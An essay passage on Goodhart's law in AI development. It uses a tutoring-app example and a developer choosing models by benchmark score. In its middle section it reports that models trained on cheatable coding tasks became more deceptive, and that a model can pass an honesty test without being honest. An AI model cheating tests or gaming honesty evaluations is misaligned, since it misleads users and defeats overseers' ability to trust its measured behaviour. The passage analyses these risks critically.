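A precise target can even make matters worse. Bengio and colleagues describe a desired outcome $A$ that is hard to define and a measurable approximation $B$. Improving $B$ improves $A$ at first, but past a certain point, by Goodhart's law, $A$ gets worse while $B$ continues to rise. Imagine a company that trains a tutoring program to keep pupils using it. If $x$ is how hard the company pushes, $B$ is time spent and $A$ is how much the pupils gain, we might have

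$$B = x, \qquad A = x - \frac{x^2}{20}$$

At $x = 10$ the pupils gain 5. At $x = 20$ they gain nothing, because the program now holds their attention with games and flattery. At $x = 30$ they lose 15, so they would have been better off without the program. Pushing usage that far would be hard with only rough measurements, but exact measurement lets the company find and keep every small change that holds a pupil for another minute.

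The danger is greater when only one side of a decision has a number. Suppose a developer must choose between two versions of a model. One scores 80 on a capability test, and the other scores 83 but seems slightly more willing to mislead users. The developer can see the three-point gain but can't say how much the difference in honesty matters. If the developer makes this kind of choice twenty times and always takes the higher score, the model may become much less honest without anyone having decided that it should.

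There is some evidence that this happens in training. Passing a program's tests is a very precise target, yet the models that OpenAI trained on coding tasks where they could cheat became more deceptive.

It would help to measure values precisely as well, but any such measure would be another proxy. For example, a model can learn to do well on an honesty test without being honest. A vague goal isn't a solution either, because a company can then choose whichever measure makes its product look good.

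A precise measure of ability is still useful as a warning. Bengio and Brynjolfsson both helped write Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI, though each wants developers to build something else. Their position is consistent, just as people can measure a river's height without wanting a flood. But a published measure can't serve only as a warning, because its list of ten domains also shows every developer which scores to raise.
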